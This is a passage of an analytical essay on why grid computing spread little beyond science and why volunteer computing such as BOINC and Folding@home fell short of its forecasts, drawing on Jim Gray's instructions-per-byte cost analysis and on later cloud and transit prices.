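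Companies that built grids from their own machines had trouble with software licences, because vendors commonly charged for each computer or processor that ran a program. A job that spread over 500 machines for an hour could need 500 licences, most of which would sit unused afterwards. A 451 Group report, described in ADTmag's *Legacy Models of Software Licensing Hindering Grid Computing Deployments* (2005), concluded that such licences were "throttling grid computing deployments".

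Users made the same complaint at a conference covered in IT World Canada's *Software licensing emerges as grid obstacle* (2004). A research director at the drug company Johnson & Johnson said its software suppliers were so small that it was very hard to persuade them to change their terms. Acxiom, a data company whose grid of 4,000 servers processed about 45 billion records a month, mostly avoided the problem by using open-source programs or writing its own.

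Software licences help explain why sharing was easier for physicists, who wrote much of their own software and could install it at any site without paying for another copy. But licences cannot explain why companies shared so little with one another, because they were just as much of a nuisance for grids inside a single company, and companies built many of those.

### The grid that worked

The LHC's planners expected its experiments to produce many petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and they did not think they could fund all the necessary computers at one site. They used computing centres in many countries instead. The resulting Worldwide LHC Computing Grid became the most successful example of grid computing.

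The CERN grid grew quickly from its original ten centres. By 2007 EGEE, which provided much of its European capacity, had about 250 sites, 36,000 processors and 5 petabytes of disk storage. EGEE also supported other sciences, with more than 80 virtual organisations in all, so these figures cover more than the CERN grid. By the early 2020s the CERN grid itself had about 170 sites in more than 40 countries and over a million processor cores. Foster and Kesselman credit it with helping physicists discover the Higgs boson, a discovery CERN announced in July 2012.

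The physicists' common goal largely overcame the computer owners' reluctance to share. Thousands of physicists at hundreds of institutions wanted results from the same few detectors. When a laboratory processed data for its experiment, it also helped its own staff, even if a colleague on another continent had submitted the job.

The grid could also rely on funding and formal commitments rather than goodwill or spare capacity. National programmes financed many of the research grids, and each site in the CERN grid signed a memorandum that was much closer to a supply contract than to a casual loan of idle machines. According to CERN (2007), the memorandum listed the resources the site would offer each virtual organisation, how quickly staff would respond to faults, and how much of the year the service would be available.

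Particle physics also divides easily into separate jobs, because a computer can simulate or analyse one collision without knowing anything about the next. BTeV, an American experiment that used Grid2003, needed about 15 seconds of computing for each simulated collision. A typical request for 2.5 million collisions therefore took about 10,400 hours of processor time:

2,500,000 × 15 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 10,400 hours

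The physicists divided this into 1,000 jobs of about ten hours each. The jobs did not have to exchange data while they ran, so slow links between sites did little harm, and a crash wasted at most ten hours of computing. A weather model is much harder to split between distant sites, because each region's weather constantly affects its neighbours.

Finally, the experiments planned from the start to keep copies of their data at centres around the world. The broker could often send a small program to a centre that already held the large file it needed, instead of moving the file.

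All this took a lot of staff time. EGEE had regional operations centres, a central operations centre, and staff on duty who opened a repair ticket when a site failed its tests. Foster and Kesselman observe that mostly "big science projects" used such grids, because the supporting services were expensive to set up and run. So sharing spread unevenly even within science. It suited large, long-lived collaborations far better than a small laboratory that needed extra computing for a month.

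### Did companies have any reason to share?

Foster and Kesselman attribute the weak commercial record partly to the missing power plants, but they also argue that sharing resources is fundamental to much of science and less often important in industry. They allow for exceptions, such as large multinational companies, which were often early adopters, and financial firms, which became heavy users of desktop grids.

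These exceptions are consistent with the explanation, because the companies that adopted grids were pooling machines for their own use. The grids were useful to them. Johnson & Johnson had needed about three months to simulate molecules for drug development on a server with 32 processors, and a grid did the work in about two weeks. Hewitt Associates, which administered employee benefits, moved its pension calculations from a mainframe to a grid. A multinational resembles a scientific collaboration in having many sites with their own computers and budgets, but its chief executive can order them to cooperate. Its grid is evidence that businesses wanted pooled computing, but not that they wanted to share it with other organizations.

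Sharing computers was difficult even within one organization. Fellows reported in HPCwire that questions of trust, control and ownership arose once a grid reached beyond a single department. Some drug companies with widely scattered sites could not use grids over long distances because moving their large data sets cost too much. The software companies Entropia and United Devices first hoped to sell businesses time on volunteers' home computers, but found few customers, partly because of worries about security. They did better selling software for companies' own office PCs.

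However, companies often work together, and the grid's designers had them in mind. *The Anatomy of the Grid* gives the example of a consortium designing a supersonic aircraft, in which each partner runs its own part of a simulation on its own computers. In 2005 Mark Linesch, who chaired the Global Grid Forum, the field's standards body, gave ADTmag the examples of a manufacturer designing aircraft seats with other organisations and a drug company working with three start-ups. The partners in these cases mainly need one another's data, designs and results, and have much less need of one another's processors. Foster and Kesselman make this distinction when they discuss standards, noting that people often want to share data but "less frequently want to share raw computing resources". This explains why companies seldom shared computers better than their general statement that industry rarely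 needs to share, and it also fits the many scientists who never joined a grid.

If technology had been the main obstacle, sharing between companies should have increased as the software improved. Some specialists expected it to. In an October 2007 talk, the IT Innovation Centre (2007) at the University of Southampton said the technology for linking different companies was "largely solved", though some operational and cultural challenges remained. It forecast production use within twelve months. EGEE's work with industry was much less advanced that year. *EGEE-II and Business* (Holsinger, 2007) reported that the oil company Total had adapted an application in Britain to run on a test grid, but still listed licensing, security and standards as barriers.

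By then a company that ran short of computing power could rent more from Amazon, so it had even less reason to negotiate with a partner. But the cloud can't be the whole explanation, because companies had shared very little in the eight years between Foster and Kesselman's book and the launch of Amazon's service.

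## When does it pay to send work to a distant computer?

Even if every owner had agreed to share, much of the work would have been too expensive to send. A distant computer needs the input data and has to return the results, and in the early 2000s long-distance data traffic was expensive compared with computing. In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a database specialist at Microsoft Research and Turing Award winner, worked out how much computing a job had to involve to justify the expense of sending it. He thanked Ian Foster, one of the grid's founders, for helping him present the argument.

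### What a dollar bought in 2003

Gray started from three prices. A computer with a 2 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory cost $2,000, a 200 GB disk cost $200, and a long-distance connection that carried one megabit per second (1 Mbps) cost $100 a month. From these he concluded that one dollar bought roughly:

- 1 GB of long-distance traffic
- 8 hours of processor time, or 10 trillion instructions (elementary steps such as an addition)
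- 1 GB of disk space
- 10 million database accesses

He warned that his numbers were good only to within a factor of three, and they need that allowance. The disk figure is exact. But a 1 Mbps connection that runs flat out for a 30-day month carries

1,000,000 bits × 2,592,000 seconds ÷ 8 ≈ 324 GB

so at $100 a month a dollar should buy about 3.2 GB. Gray's 1 GB makes sense if the connection is busy a third of the time, or if other costs are included. A year earlier, Gray, Chong and colleagues (2002), in *TeraScale SneakerNet*, had estimated that staff, routers and support more than doubled the raw price of bandwidth. Eight hours of processor time for a dollar spreads the $2,000 over 16,000 hours, which is about right for a machine that lasts three years and is busy 60% of the time.

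Gray's count of 10 trillion instructions in eight hours is low, even though processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A 2 GHz processor goes through about 58 trillion clock cycles in that time, so the count implies only about one instruction every six cycles. It also makes some of his later numbers inconsistent with one another.

### The break-even point

Suppose a job takes I instructions and needs B bytes of traffic, counting input and output together. At Gray's prices, running it at home costs I ÷ 10^13 dollars and the traffic for running it elsewhere costs B ÷ 10^9 dollars. If the remote computer is free, sending the job away pays when

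I ÷ 10^13 > B ÷ 10^9, which means I ÷ B > 10,000

Sending a job to a distant computer therefore saves money only if the job performs more than 10,000 instructions for each byte it sends or receives. Below that level, computing locally costs less than moving the data, even if the distant computer is free to use.

The same sum works for a remote computer that is merely cheaper. If its owner charges a fraction r of what the job would cost at home, the sender saves only the remaining 1 − r, and the condition becomes

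I ÷ B > 10,000 ÷ (1 − r)

If the distant computer charges half the home price, a job needs 20,000 instructions per byte to be worth sending. At a 10% discount it needs 100,000. If the prices are the same, no job is worth sending, however much computing it involves. The traffic may also cost more than the formula assumes. In a 2003 interview with ACM Queue, Gray said Microsoft paid about $1 for each gigabyte it sent or received. For an organisation that pays at both ends, all these thresholds double.

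Gray thought outsourcing became "really attractive" only above the break-even point, at about 30,000 instructions per byte, where the computing is worth three times as much as the network traffic. His conclusion set a stricter threshold: on-demand computing was economical only for jobs of about 100,000 instructions per byte, or a day of processor time per gigabyte.

Gray did not derive the figure of 100,000. A tenfold margin is reasonable, though, because if each of the two prices could be wrong by a factor of three, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of nine. The two versions of the rule also don't quite match, because the instruction count is low. At his prices, 100,000 instructions per byte costs $10 per gigabyte, while a day of processor time costs $3. Measured in hours, the strict threshold therefore has the same three-to-one margin as the milder one.

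People remembered the strict version of Gray's rule. According to an attendee's notes, *Jim Grey on Distributed Computing Economics* (2004), Gray told an audience at the University of Utah in April 2004 to export a task only if it needed more than 100,000 instructions per byte and the remote computer cost nothing.

### Which jobs passed

The table applies Gray's dollar prices to five of his examples. A ratio of 1 to 1 corresponds to 10,000 instructions per byte.

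| Job | Traffic | Processor time | Cost of traffic | Value of computing | Computing to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SETI@home task | 0.5 MB | 12 hours | $0.0005 | $1.50 | 3,000 to 1 |
| One web page | 9 KB | 0.03 seconds | $0.0000088 | $0.0000012 | 1 to 7 |
| One film frame | 250 MB | 10 hours | $0.25 | $1.25 | 5 to 1 |
| One very long protein search | 40 GB | 40 days | $40 | $120 | 3 to 1 |
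| Crack-propagation simulation | 10.1 GB | 7 years | $10 | $7,700 | 760 to 1 |

SETI@home was close to an ideal case for sending work to distant computers. Gray estimated that it had obtained more than a billion dollars' worth of processor time for about a million dollars of network traffic. He put the ratio at 10,000 to 1, and in the Utah talk, using slightly different prices, at 1,500 to 1. On any of these figures, the work was easily worth sending out. The computing was free to the project but not to the volunteers, who by Gray's estimate also donated about $100 million of electricity, a hundred times the cost of the traffic.

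Serving a web page from a distant computer was far from worthwhile, because the network made up 88% of the cost. Copying a 100 MB file was worse, at 99%. For an email transaction on Hotmail, computing and network costs were about equal. Loading data into a database took about 1,000 instructions per byte, a tenth of the roughly 10,000 needed to break even. The software that picked out stars and galaxies for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey took about 10,000.

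In the web example, a page has to cross the internet to reach its reader whoever runs the server, so moving the server to a distant data centre need not add much traffic. Gray's test makes most sense if B counts only the extra traffic that the move causes. On that reading, a web server is unsuitable for strangers' PCs but may work well in a rented building.

Film rendering does enough computation per byte to be worth sending to a distant computer. Gray imagined sending a 50 MB description of a scene to a distant machine, which would compute for ten hours and return a 200 MB image. His contact at Pixar estimated that the images in *Toy Story 2* took 200,000 to 600,000 instructions per byte, well above the strict threshold. Calculating from dollar prices gives only 50,000, again because of the low instruction count, but that is still above 30,000.

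The most instructive case is the crack simulation, which modelled how a crack spreads through a mechanical object. It ran at the Cornell Theory Center on a Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary PCs joined by a fast local network. It took in about 100 MB, produced 10 GB and used more than seven years of processor time, which is over a million instructions per byte. That ratio easily passes the simple test for a grid job, but it counts only input and output, and the processors also had to exchange data constantly as the crack grew. This cost almost nothing inside the cluster, since Gray reckoned local networking to be 10,000 times cheaper than the internet. If the processors had been in different cities, those messages would have been long-distance traffic and counted towards B.

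So the whole simulation could have run on a distant cluster, but not across scattered machines. Gray said the same of fluid dynamics, which also produces a continuous stream of output. He concluded that few computations exceeded his threshold and that most were better suited to a cluster.

### Moving the program instead

For everything else, Gray advised putting the computation near the data. In a protein search, for example, biologists compare a sequence against a reference database, which was then about 40 GB. Sending that database to a free computer made sense only for the rare search that ran for 40 days or more, and most searches took a few minutes. Gray proposed dedicated servers that kept the whole database in memory, so that biologists only had to send a short question and receive a short answer. Such a server would cost less than $20,000 and could run a typical one-minute search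 for a fraction of a cent.

When large data sets had to move, Gray preferred to send them by post. He and his colleagues calculated that a terabyte would take three months over a 1 Mbps connection, and that even the largest commercial links cost more than $600 per terabyte. Sending seven disks by overnight parcel cost about $190 per terabyte if the disks made ten trips, and the whole transfer took less than two days. Disk formats caused so much trouble that Gray began posting complete computers, which the recipient only had to plug in. He admitted to ACM Queue that this was a security risk, calling a strange computer inside the firewall "the ultimate virus".

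Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005) applied the principle to science in *Petascale Computational Systems*. They thought most scientific tasks fell well below 10,000 instructions per byte, and complained that much middleware treated moving data as free. They had worked on sending data from CERN to Pasadena at a gigabyte per second, and concluded that anyone who needed the data again should keep the copy. They approved of the Large Hadron Collider's plan to keep copies of its data at regional centres.

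### Which way prices moved

Gray said his analysis would fail if telecom prices fell faster than Moore's law (the steady improvement in what a chip can do for its price) and become stronger if they fell more slowly. He saw no sign that they were falling faster. In January 2007, insideHPC's *The economics of distributed computing* judged that the analysis was holding up, because telecom prices had not fallen faster than Moore's law between 2003 and 2006.

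*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), a report on cloud computing from the University of California, Berkeley, repeated Gray's calculation with 2008 prices.

| What $1 bought | 2003 | 2008 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance traffic | 1 GB | 2.7 GB | 2.7 times |
| Processor time | 8 hours | 128 hours | 16 times |
| Disk space | 1 GB | 10 GB | 10 times |

Computing had become cheaper much faster than traffic, so the case for sending work away had weakened. The break-even point rises by the ratio of the two improvements:

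10,000 × 16 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 59,000 instructions per byte

The direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is not. The sixteenfold gain assumes that a program can keep all eight cores (separate processors) of a 2008 server busy. The Berkeley figure for traffic may also be too pessimistic. DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010* (2010) shows that American prices for internet transit, the wholesale service that connects a network to the rest of the internet, fell from $120 per Mbps in 2003 to $12 in 2008. A tenfold fall would put the break-even point at only 16,000. The source describes its data as anecdotal, gathered by asking 30 to 50 people at industry conferences, but the research firm TeleGeography found a similar median price of $13 in London in 2008, according to Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply*. Prices also depended on volume. A 2004 list quoted by Künzler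 (2004), in *Re: Current street prices for US Internet Transit*, shows American customers paying $125 per Mbps for a small connection and $30 for one a thousand times larger.

Wholesale traffic has since become much cheaper. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) gives a median price of $0.08 per Mbps for the largest common connections in major American and European cities, about 1/150 of DrPeering's 2008 price. Amazon charged $0.10 an hour for its basic machine in 2008 and now charges $0.04 to $0.05 for an extra hour of one virtual processor on some small machines, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. Because that hourly price has only about halved, a processor would have to do about 75 times more work in an hour for computing to have kept pace with the fall in traffic prices. Modern processors are nowhere near that much faster for ordinary programs. Relative to rented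 computing, wholesale traffic has therefore probably met the condition under which Gray said his analysis would fail.

Cloud customers don't pay the wholesale price, though. In February 2010, Amazon cut its standard charge for sending data out to the internet from $0.17 to $0.15 per gigabyte (Barr, 2010, *AWS Outbound Data Transfer Prices Reduced By $0.02/GB*). The charge is now $0.09. Sending a gigabyte out of Amazon still costs about as much as two hours of processor time.

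### How good a forecaster was Gray?

Gray was right about most uses of the grid. Businesses mainly wanted to process large amounts of data with fairly little computing per byte, and some drug companies found that moving their data between sites cost too much. Grids also had many other problems, including certificates and software licences, so their failure to spread does not by itself confirm his arithmetic. But he gave a number that anyone could check against a particular job and said in advance what would overturn it, and few market forecasters of the time did either.

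Gray predicted much less accurately who would supply computing. "Most applications do not benefit from megaservice economies of scale," he wrote, meaning services on the scale of Google or Hotmail. He thought outsourcing saved money only when almost every customer needed the same application, such as payroll or email. He had some evidence, since the hosting company Exodus had gone bankrupt and its competitor Loudcloud had disappeared. In the Utah talk he also doubted the business of selling low-level services such as disk blocks and files, noting that few companies had succeeded. Within two years Amazon was renting out storage, and a few months after that it was renting out plain computers.

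Gray had the relevant figures. He reported that 25 people ran Google's 10,000 servers, about 400 servers each, while other companies needed an administrator for every 100. But he thought this saving was limited to services with one giant application. Much of it actually came from running large numbers of similar machines, and virtual machines let each customer run something different on them. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that by 2006, very large data centres paid about a seventh as much for network capacity as medium-sized ones did.

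Gray's formula also left out time. Armbrust and colleagues describe a biology laboratory whose experiments each produce 500 GB of data, which its own computers take 50 hours to process. A thousand rented machines could do it in one hour for $100, but uploading the data would take 55 hours, so the laboratory uses its own computers. If it mails a disk instead, the whole job takes about 20 hours and costs around $200, so it decides to rent. The work needs only two processor-hours per gigabyte, far below Gray's strict threshold, but the laboratory pays for the machines because it gets the results sooner.

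On hardware costs alone, renting looked much more expensive than owning. The Berkeley report puts the 2008 price of renting a dollar's worth of processor time from Amazon at $2.56, but its own formula, 128 hours on two machines at $0.10 an hour, gives $25.60. By the inequality for paid machines, renting was not worthwhile. Customers had reasons to rent that the inequality leaves out, such as paying only for the hours they needed.

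Cloud companies still ended up following Gray's main principle, by keeping customers' data in the same buildings as the processors. An analysis that performs 1,000 instructions per byte isn't worth sending to a distant computer if it runs only once. But if the customer uploads the data once and runs a hundred such analyses on it, the computer performs 100,000 instructions for each byte sent over the internet, which meets even the strict threshold. Gray had described this arrangement for protein searches, but he didn't expect it to become the general way of selling computing.

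Amazon's prices encouraged customers to compute near their data from early on. By 2009 Amazon charged nothing for traffic between its storage and its rented computers, and it hosted large public data sets, such as the US census, for free. Armbrust and colleagues expected these to attract paying work. Traffic between storage and computers in the same region is still free, while sending a gigabyte out to the internet costs $0.09, according to AWS's *NAT Gateway Pricing*. At the median wholesale price, a connection in constant use carries a gigabyte for about $0.00025, roughly 1/360 of Amazon's charge. Computation therefore stays near the data today partly because of the provider's prices, whereas in 2003 the reason was the price of telecommunications. Amazon now waives the charge for eligible customers who move all their data elsewhere, and from 12 January 2027 the European Union will ban such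 fees when a customer switches provider, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

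## Why did volunteer computing fall short of its forecasts?

Volunteer computing projects got a great deal of computing for very little money, but David Anderson, the field's main advocate, forecast hundreds of times more than volunteers supplied even at their peak. The price of network traffic can't explain the shortfall, because SETI@home passed Gray's cost test by a wider margin than any of his other examples.

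### From SETI@home to BOINC

Anderson taught computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, until 1992. In early 1995 his former teaching assistant David Gedye told him about an idea for using the public's home computers in research. According to Anderson's memoir, *A brief history of BOINC* (2022), the resulting project, SETI@home, opened in May 1999, and about a year of heavy press coverage brought in more than a million volunteers. At one point they supplied over 1,000 years of computer time a day, equivalent to 365,000 computers running around the clock.

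Folding@home, which opened at Stanford University in October 2000, simulated how proteins fold. One processor could simulate about a nanosecond of folding per day, so simulating ten microseconds would have taken 27 years. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about twelve months.

SETI@home's original program handled both the science and the networking, so volunteers had to install a new version whenever the scientists changed their analysis. Anderson separated the two in BOINC (the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing), open-source middleware that he began writing in late 2001 for any research project to use. The US National Science Foundation funded much of the work, and the first BOINC project opened in 2004. A volunteer installs BOINC and chooses projects. The program then requests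 a job from each project's server, downloads the input, computes in the background and uploads the result. The volunteer's computer starts every exchange, so BOINC works behind most home firewalls. A BOINC project needed only the volunteer's permission to use a computer, whereas a scientist using a grid needed permission from every site.

In *BOINC* (2018), Anderson estimated that a large project cost its scientists about $100,000 a year to run and received about one petaFLOPS of computing power, which would have cost $42 million a year from Amazon. FLOPS are floating-point operations (arithmetic with decimal numbers) per second. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOPS, a petaFLOPS is 10^15 and an exaFLOPS is 10^18.

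### Checking the work of strangers

A volunteer's computer might return a wrong answer because it had malfunctioned, or because its owner had faked the work to climb the public rankings of contributors. BOINC's basic remedy is to repeat each job:

1. The server sends the same job to two unrelated computers.
2. If the results agree, the project accepts them and gives both volunteers credit.
3. If they disagree, the server sends the job to another computer, and carries on until enough results agree or the job reaches a limit on attempts.

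Two correct results may not be identical, because processors round numbers slightly differently. For many calculations, a project can accept two results that agree within a set tolerance. But in simulations of molecules, tiny rounding differences grow until two valid results look very different. BOINC can send all copies of such a job to computers of the same type, which round in the same way.

Running everything twice halves the useful capacity, so BOINC counts how many results in a row each computer has got right. Once the count is high enough, the server repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. According to Anderson, the average job then needs little more than one run, and few errors get through even if some volunteers are malicious. Untrustworthy machines therefore reduce BOINC's useful capacity by a factor of about two at worst, which is tiny compared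 with the errors in the forecasts.

### An exaFLOPS by 2010

In October 2009, in a talk titled *The Global Status of Citizen Cyberscience* (2009), Anderson said that volunteer computing had the potential to reach an exaFLOPS by 2010:

4,000,000 GPUs × 1 teraFLOPS × 0.25 = 1 exaFLOPS

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip designed for computer graphics that can also do many scientific calculations at once. The factor of 0.25 allowed for when a volunteer's GPU was unavailable. Volunteers were then supplying about 10 petaFLOPS, a hundredth of the forecast.

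By March 2011 the total had risen only to 14 petaFLOPS, as Anderson reported in his talk *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (2011). About 41% of the 800,000 participating computers, or roughly 330,000, had a usable GPU, which was a twelfth of the number in the 2009 calculation. In the same talk, Anderson estimated the potential at about 1,000 exaFLOPS "today", which would have required most of the world's 1.5 billion PCs to take part, each with a GPU of about one teraFLOPS.

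He reached the same total by a different route in May 2012, in *Volunteer Computing in the Next Decade* (2012). This time he estimated the capacity five years ahead:

50,000,000 computers × 20 teraFLOPS = 1,000 exaFLOPS

Ordinary processors would add another 50 exaFLOPS. Anderson based the number of computers on a poll that asked people whether they would pay $5 a month to help with research on cancer, climate change or the Higgs boson. About 5% said yes, and 5% of 1.5 billion PCs is 75 million, but Anderson used 50 million and marked the figure with a question mark.

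These were estimates of what volunteers could supply if enough of them joined, and Anderson told the 2012 audience that the approach required "a leap of faith". He was also trying to persuade scientists to include volunteer computing in their grant proposals. But he attached dates to the estimates, and the participation he reported was falling, from 900,000 computers in 2009 to 800,000 in 2011 and 700,000 in 2012. (The 2009 figure may include some Folding@home machines.) Reaching 50 million by 2017 would have required growth of about 135% a year.

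### A miss by a factor of 24,000

On 17 March 2020 BOINC delivered 41.5 petaFLOPS from more than 790,000 active computers, according to Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*. The total fell short of the 2012 forecast by a factor of about 24,000, which splits into two parts:

| | Forecast for 2017 | BOINC in March 2020 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
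| Number of computers | 50 million | 790,000 | 63 times |
| Speed per computer | 20 teraFLOPS | 0.053 teraFLOPS | 380 times |
| Total | 1,000 exaFLOPS | 0.0415 exaFLOPS | 24,000 times |

The error in speed was larger than the error in participation, but much of it came from comparing a peak speed with the work that volunteers' computers actually delivered. Anderson's 20 teraFLOPS was the most a chip could do if it never paused. In the same talk, he reported that volunteers' computers were available 70% of the time and that only 40% had a usable GPU. Applying those two figures alone would have cut the forecast from 1,000 exaFLOPS to 280.

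The hardware was also slower than Anderson had expected. In 2018 he put the peak speed of a current PC at just over 3 teraFLOPS and its availability at 60%, for an average of 1.8 teraFLOPS. The average BOINC computer delivered only a thirty-fourth of that. Volunteers' machines were mostly modern, but scientific programs rarely use a GPU's full speed, and many BOINC projects had no GPU program.

An earlier count is closer to the forecast than the 2020 figure, even though the 2020 figure allowed almost three extra years of growth after the target date. Anderson's 2018 paper reported 93 petaFLOPS from about 700,000 devices, which reduces the miss to a factor of about 11,000. That count covers volunteer computing in general, so it may include projects outside BOINC.

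In the same paper he forecast a "near-term potential capacity" of hundreds of exaFLOPS. He now allowed for availability, and assumed that 5 to 10% of people would take part:

2 billion PCs × 3 teraFLOPS × 5–10% × 60% ≈ 180–360 exaFLOPS

But the 5 to 10% figure came from studies of people who had learned about volunteer computing, and Anderson applied it to everyone with a PC. The devices then taking part equaled about 0.035% of the world's PCs.

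### Folding@home's exaFLOPS

Volunteer computing did reach an exaFLOPS, but ten years later than forecast and outside BOINC. In early March 2020 Folding@home delivered about 98.7 petaFLOPS, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push*. The project then began studying the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, and in less than three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). On 13 April, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020), Folding@home announced that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Diskin and colleagues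 give the April figure as 2.43 exaFLOPS.

That figure is a high estimate. AnandTech (2020) reported that Folding@home's statistics included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since stopped. Folding@home also gave speeds in two ways, and the larger number, which converts a GPU's work into the operations an ordinary PC processor would need, was about double the other. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only the devices that took part during a three-day period and made cautious assumptions about their speed. They estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. This was still five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer. No supercomputer reached an exaFLOPS until Frontier did in 2022. Anderson was therefore right when he told his 2012 audience that volunteer computing was "the shortest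 path to ExaFLOPS computing".

The computing was also useful. Volunteers' computers simulated a tenth of a second of protein motion in total, a huge amount for simulations that follow every atom. In the simulations, the virus's spike protein opened much wider than laboratory images had suggested, and the virus's proteins had more than 50 hidden pockets where a drug might bind.

The pandemic gave people an unusually strong reason to join. Zimmerman and colleagues write that many liked having something to do when they felt helpless. By its own count, Folding@home already had about 1.5 exaFLOPS on 25 March, less than three weeks before the April announcement. Anderson later described Folding@home as "holding steady", without saying at what level, and treated the pandemic as a brief interruption in BOINC's long decline. Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that studies proteins, averaged about 490 teraFLOPS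 in September 2020 and has since fallen to about 70.

SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, when it still had about 145,000 active computers, and has been in hibernation ever since. On 13 August 2026, BOINC had about 25,000 active participants, whose 131,000 computers delivered 15.2 petaFLOPS. That was only slightly more than in 2012, because the average computer did about seven times as much work but the number of computers had fallen by four fifths. In his memoir, Anderson gives a lower figure of 60,000 computers, down from a peak of perhaps 700,000, but admits that he didn't keep records.

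### Why so few people joined

The 5% in Anderson's poll had said they would pay for research, which is much easier than installing a program and leaving it running. When David Toth, then a computer science professor, described BOINC to three groups of students for a study, about 5% said they would definitely run it. In both cases a researcher had just told people about the idea, but most computer owners had never heard of it.

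Those who did join often left. In the 2012 talk Anderson said that a computer stayed active for about 100 days on average. To keep 50 million computers active, volunteer projects would therefore have needed about 500,000 new ones every day:

50,000,000 ÷ 100 days = 500,000 a day

Even during the pandemic, Folding@home gained a net of only about 11,000 devices a day. Projects on the scale Anderson imagined would have needed constant publicity. "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs," he writes. Newspapers and television covered SETI@home in its first year without any effort on his part, but BOINC got very little publicity. Staff in the NSF's publicity office were interested in promoting it, but he believes someone senior vetoed the idea. When BOINC was released for Android phones, a financial news service ran the only story.

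Companies did not make up for this. Sony installed BOINC on its laptops for customers who agreed, which brought in about 40,000 computers for a while. The phone maker HTC planned to offer BOINC during setup of its new flagship phone, but lost interest after a rival phone hurt its sales. Intel and Samsung also ran campaigns, but none of these efforts produced a large, lasting increase in volunteers.

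Volunteers also faced higher electricity bills, more heat and noisier fans, and some worried about security. These drawbacks probably discouraged many people from joining, and especially from staying. But hundreds of thousands of new volunteers joined Folding@home in 2020 despite the same drawbacks. The drawbacks seem to have mattered less than whether people had heard of a project and cared about its purpose.

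In a 2012 talk, Anderson was already listing battery-powered devices, energy-saving features and closed systems such as Apple's iOS among his concerns. BOINC works by downloading programs and running them, which Apple's rules bar apps from doing. On Android, BOINC by default computes only while the phone is charging and its battery is nearly full. These limits kept volunteer computing from using most of the capacity of billions of phones. But they can't explain why so few of the world's PCs were used for volunteer computing, since BOINC ran on all the main PC operating systems.

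SETI@home lost about half its volunteers when it switched to BOINC, falling from about 600,000 to about 300,000. Many disliked the new software's complexity, and its main window looked like a spreadsheet. Folding@home tried BOINC but kept its own program. Its technical staff thought that "life is too short to use BOINC", and Anderson concedes that they had a point. SETI@home's switch helps explain why BOINC was small in 2009, but not why Anderson expected it to grow so much, since the forecasts came years later and already started from the smaller base.

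### Too few projects

BOINC was also limited by how few scientists started projects. Anderson had expected projects to publicise themselves as they competed for volunteers. But each research group had to run a server, adapt its programs for several kinds of computer and find its own volunteers, with no guarantee that anyone would join. Most scientists didn't want to take that risk, and after the first few years only about one new project a year appeared. In 2017 Anderson launched Science United, which lets volunteers choose fields of research and assigns their computers to projects automatically, so that a new project can count on some computing power. He now thinks he should have started with this model.

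Slow results were less of an obstacle than one might expect, because many researchers could accept a longer wait in exchange for free computing. *A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing* describes a simulation that took 2.5 hours on a research team's own machines. On Ibercivis, a Spanish volunteer platform, the team waited up to 10.8 hours but paid nothing.

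Institutions gave BOINC grants but rarely used it. The NSF funded Anderson for years, but he thought it never took volunteer computing seriously as a way to supply scientists with computing power. He suggested that universities connect the PCs in their computer rooms and recruit their alumni, but only the University of Westminster tried it, and only briefly. A Texas supercomputing centre used NSF money to work on sending some of its users' jobs to volunteers. The biomedical application it chose involved private data, which ruled out using strangers' computers, and the project ended soon after the staff member in charge left.

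Anderson suspects that cloud companies, supercomputing centres and chip makers had reason to dislike a free competitor. His evidence is thin. He describes poorly attended talks at Amazon and Google and slow replies from Microsoft, but one would expect the same from companies that saw little use for BOINC. He is more convincing about his own mistakes, perhaps because they were awkward to admit. He kept adding features that only one project wanted, wrote confusing documentation, and grades himself C- as leader of the volunteer computing movement.

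### Selling donated time

Several companies founded between 1998 and 2002, including Entropia and United Devices, tried to build businesses on the idle time of home computers. In 2000 United Devices hired Anderson as its chief technology officer and offered to let SETI@home use its software for free. He left after about a year, when new colleagues wanted to rewrite the software from scratch. In March 2002 the company sued him, alleging that BOINC used its trade secrets, but it soon dropped the case. IBM at first ran its charitable project, World Community Grid, on United Devices' software and later moved it to BOINC.

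Later ventures had little more success. Charity Engine, which used BOINC, gave computer owners lottery tickets instead of wages, because people respond more to a large prize than to a tiny income. Ankr tried to use security features in recent processors to keep customers' data secret from the computers' owners, but these features allowed programs only a small amount of memory. The founders of Anbince, a Chinese start-up, wanted to put BOINC on a billion computers and sell the capacity as Amazon does, but they could not find investors. Anderson concluded that there was "no commercial market for volunteer computing", mainly because customers did not want their data on strangers' machines.

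Low pay was also a problem. Anderson estimated that a company paying PC owners by the hour would give each only a dollar or two a month. A PC that draws an extra 50 watts all month uses an extra 36 kilowatt-hours, which cost more than $2 where electricity is above about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many owners would have lost money by selling their computer time, although some were happy to donate it.

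## Why did renting computers by the hour fail for Sun and succeed for Amazon?

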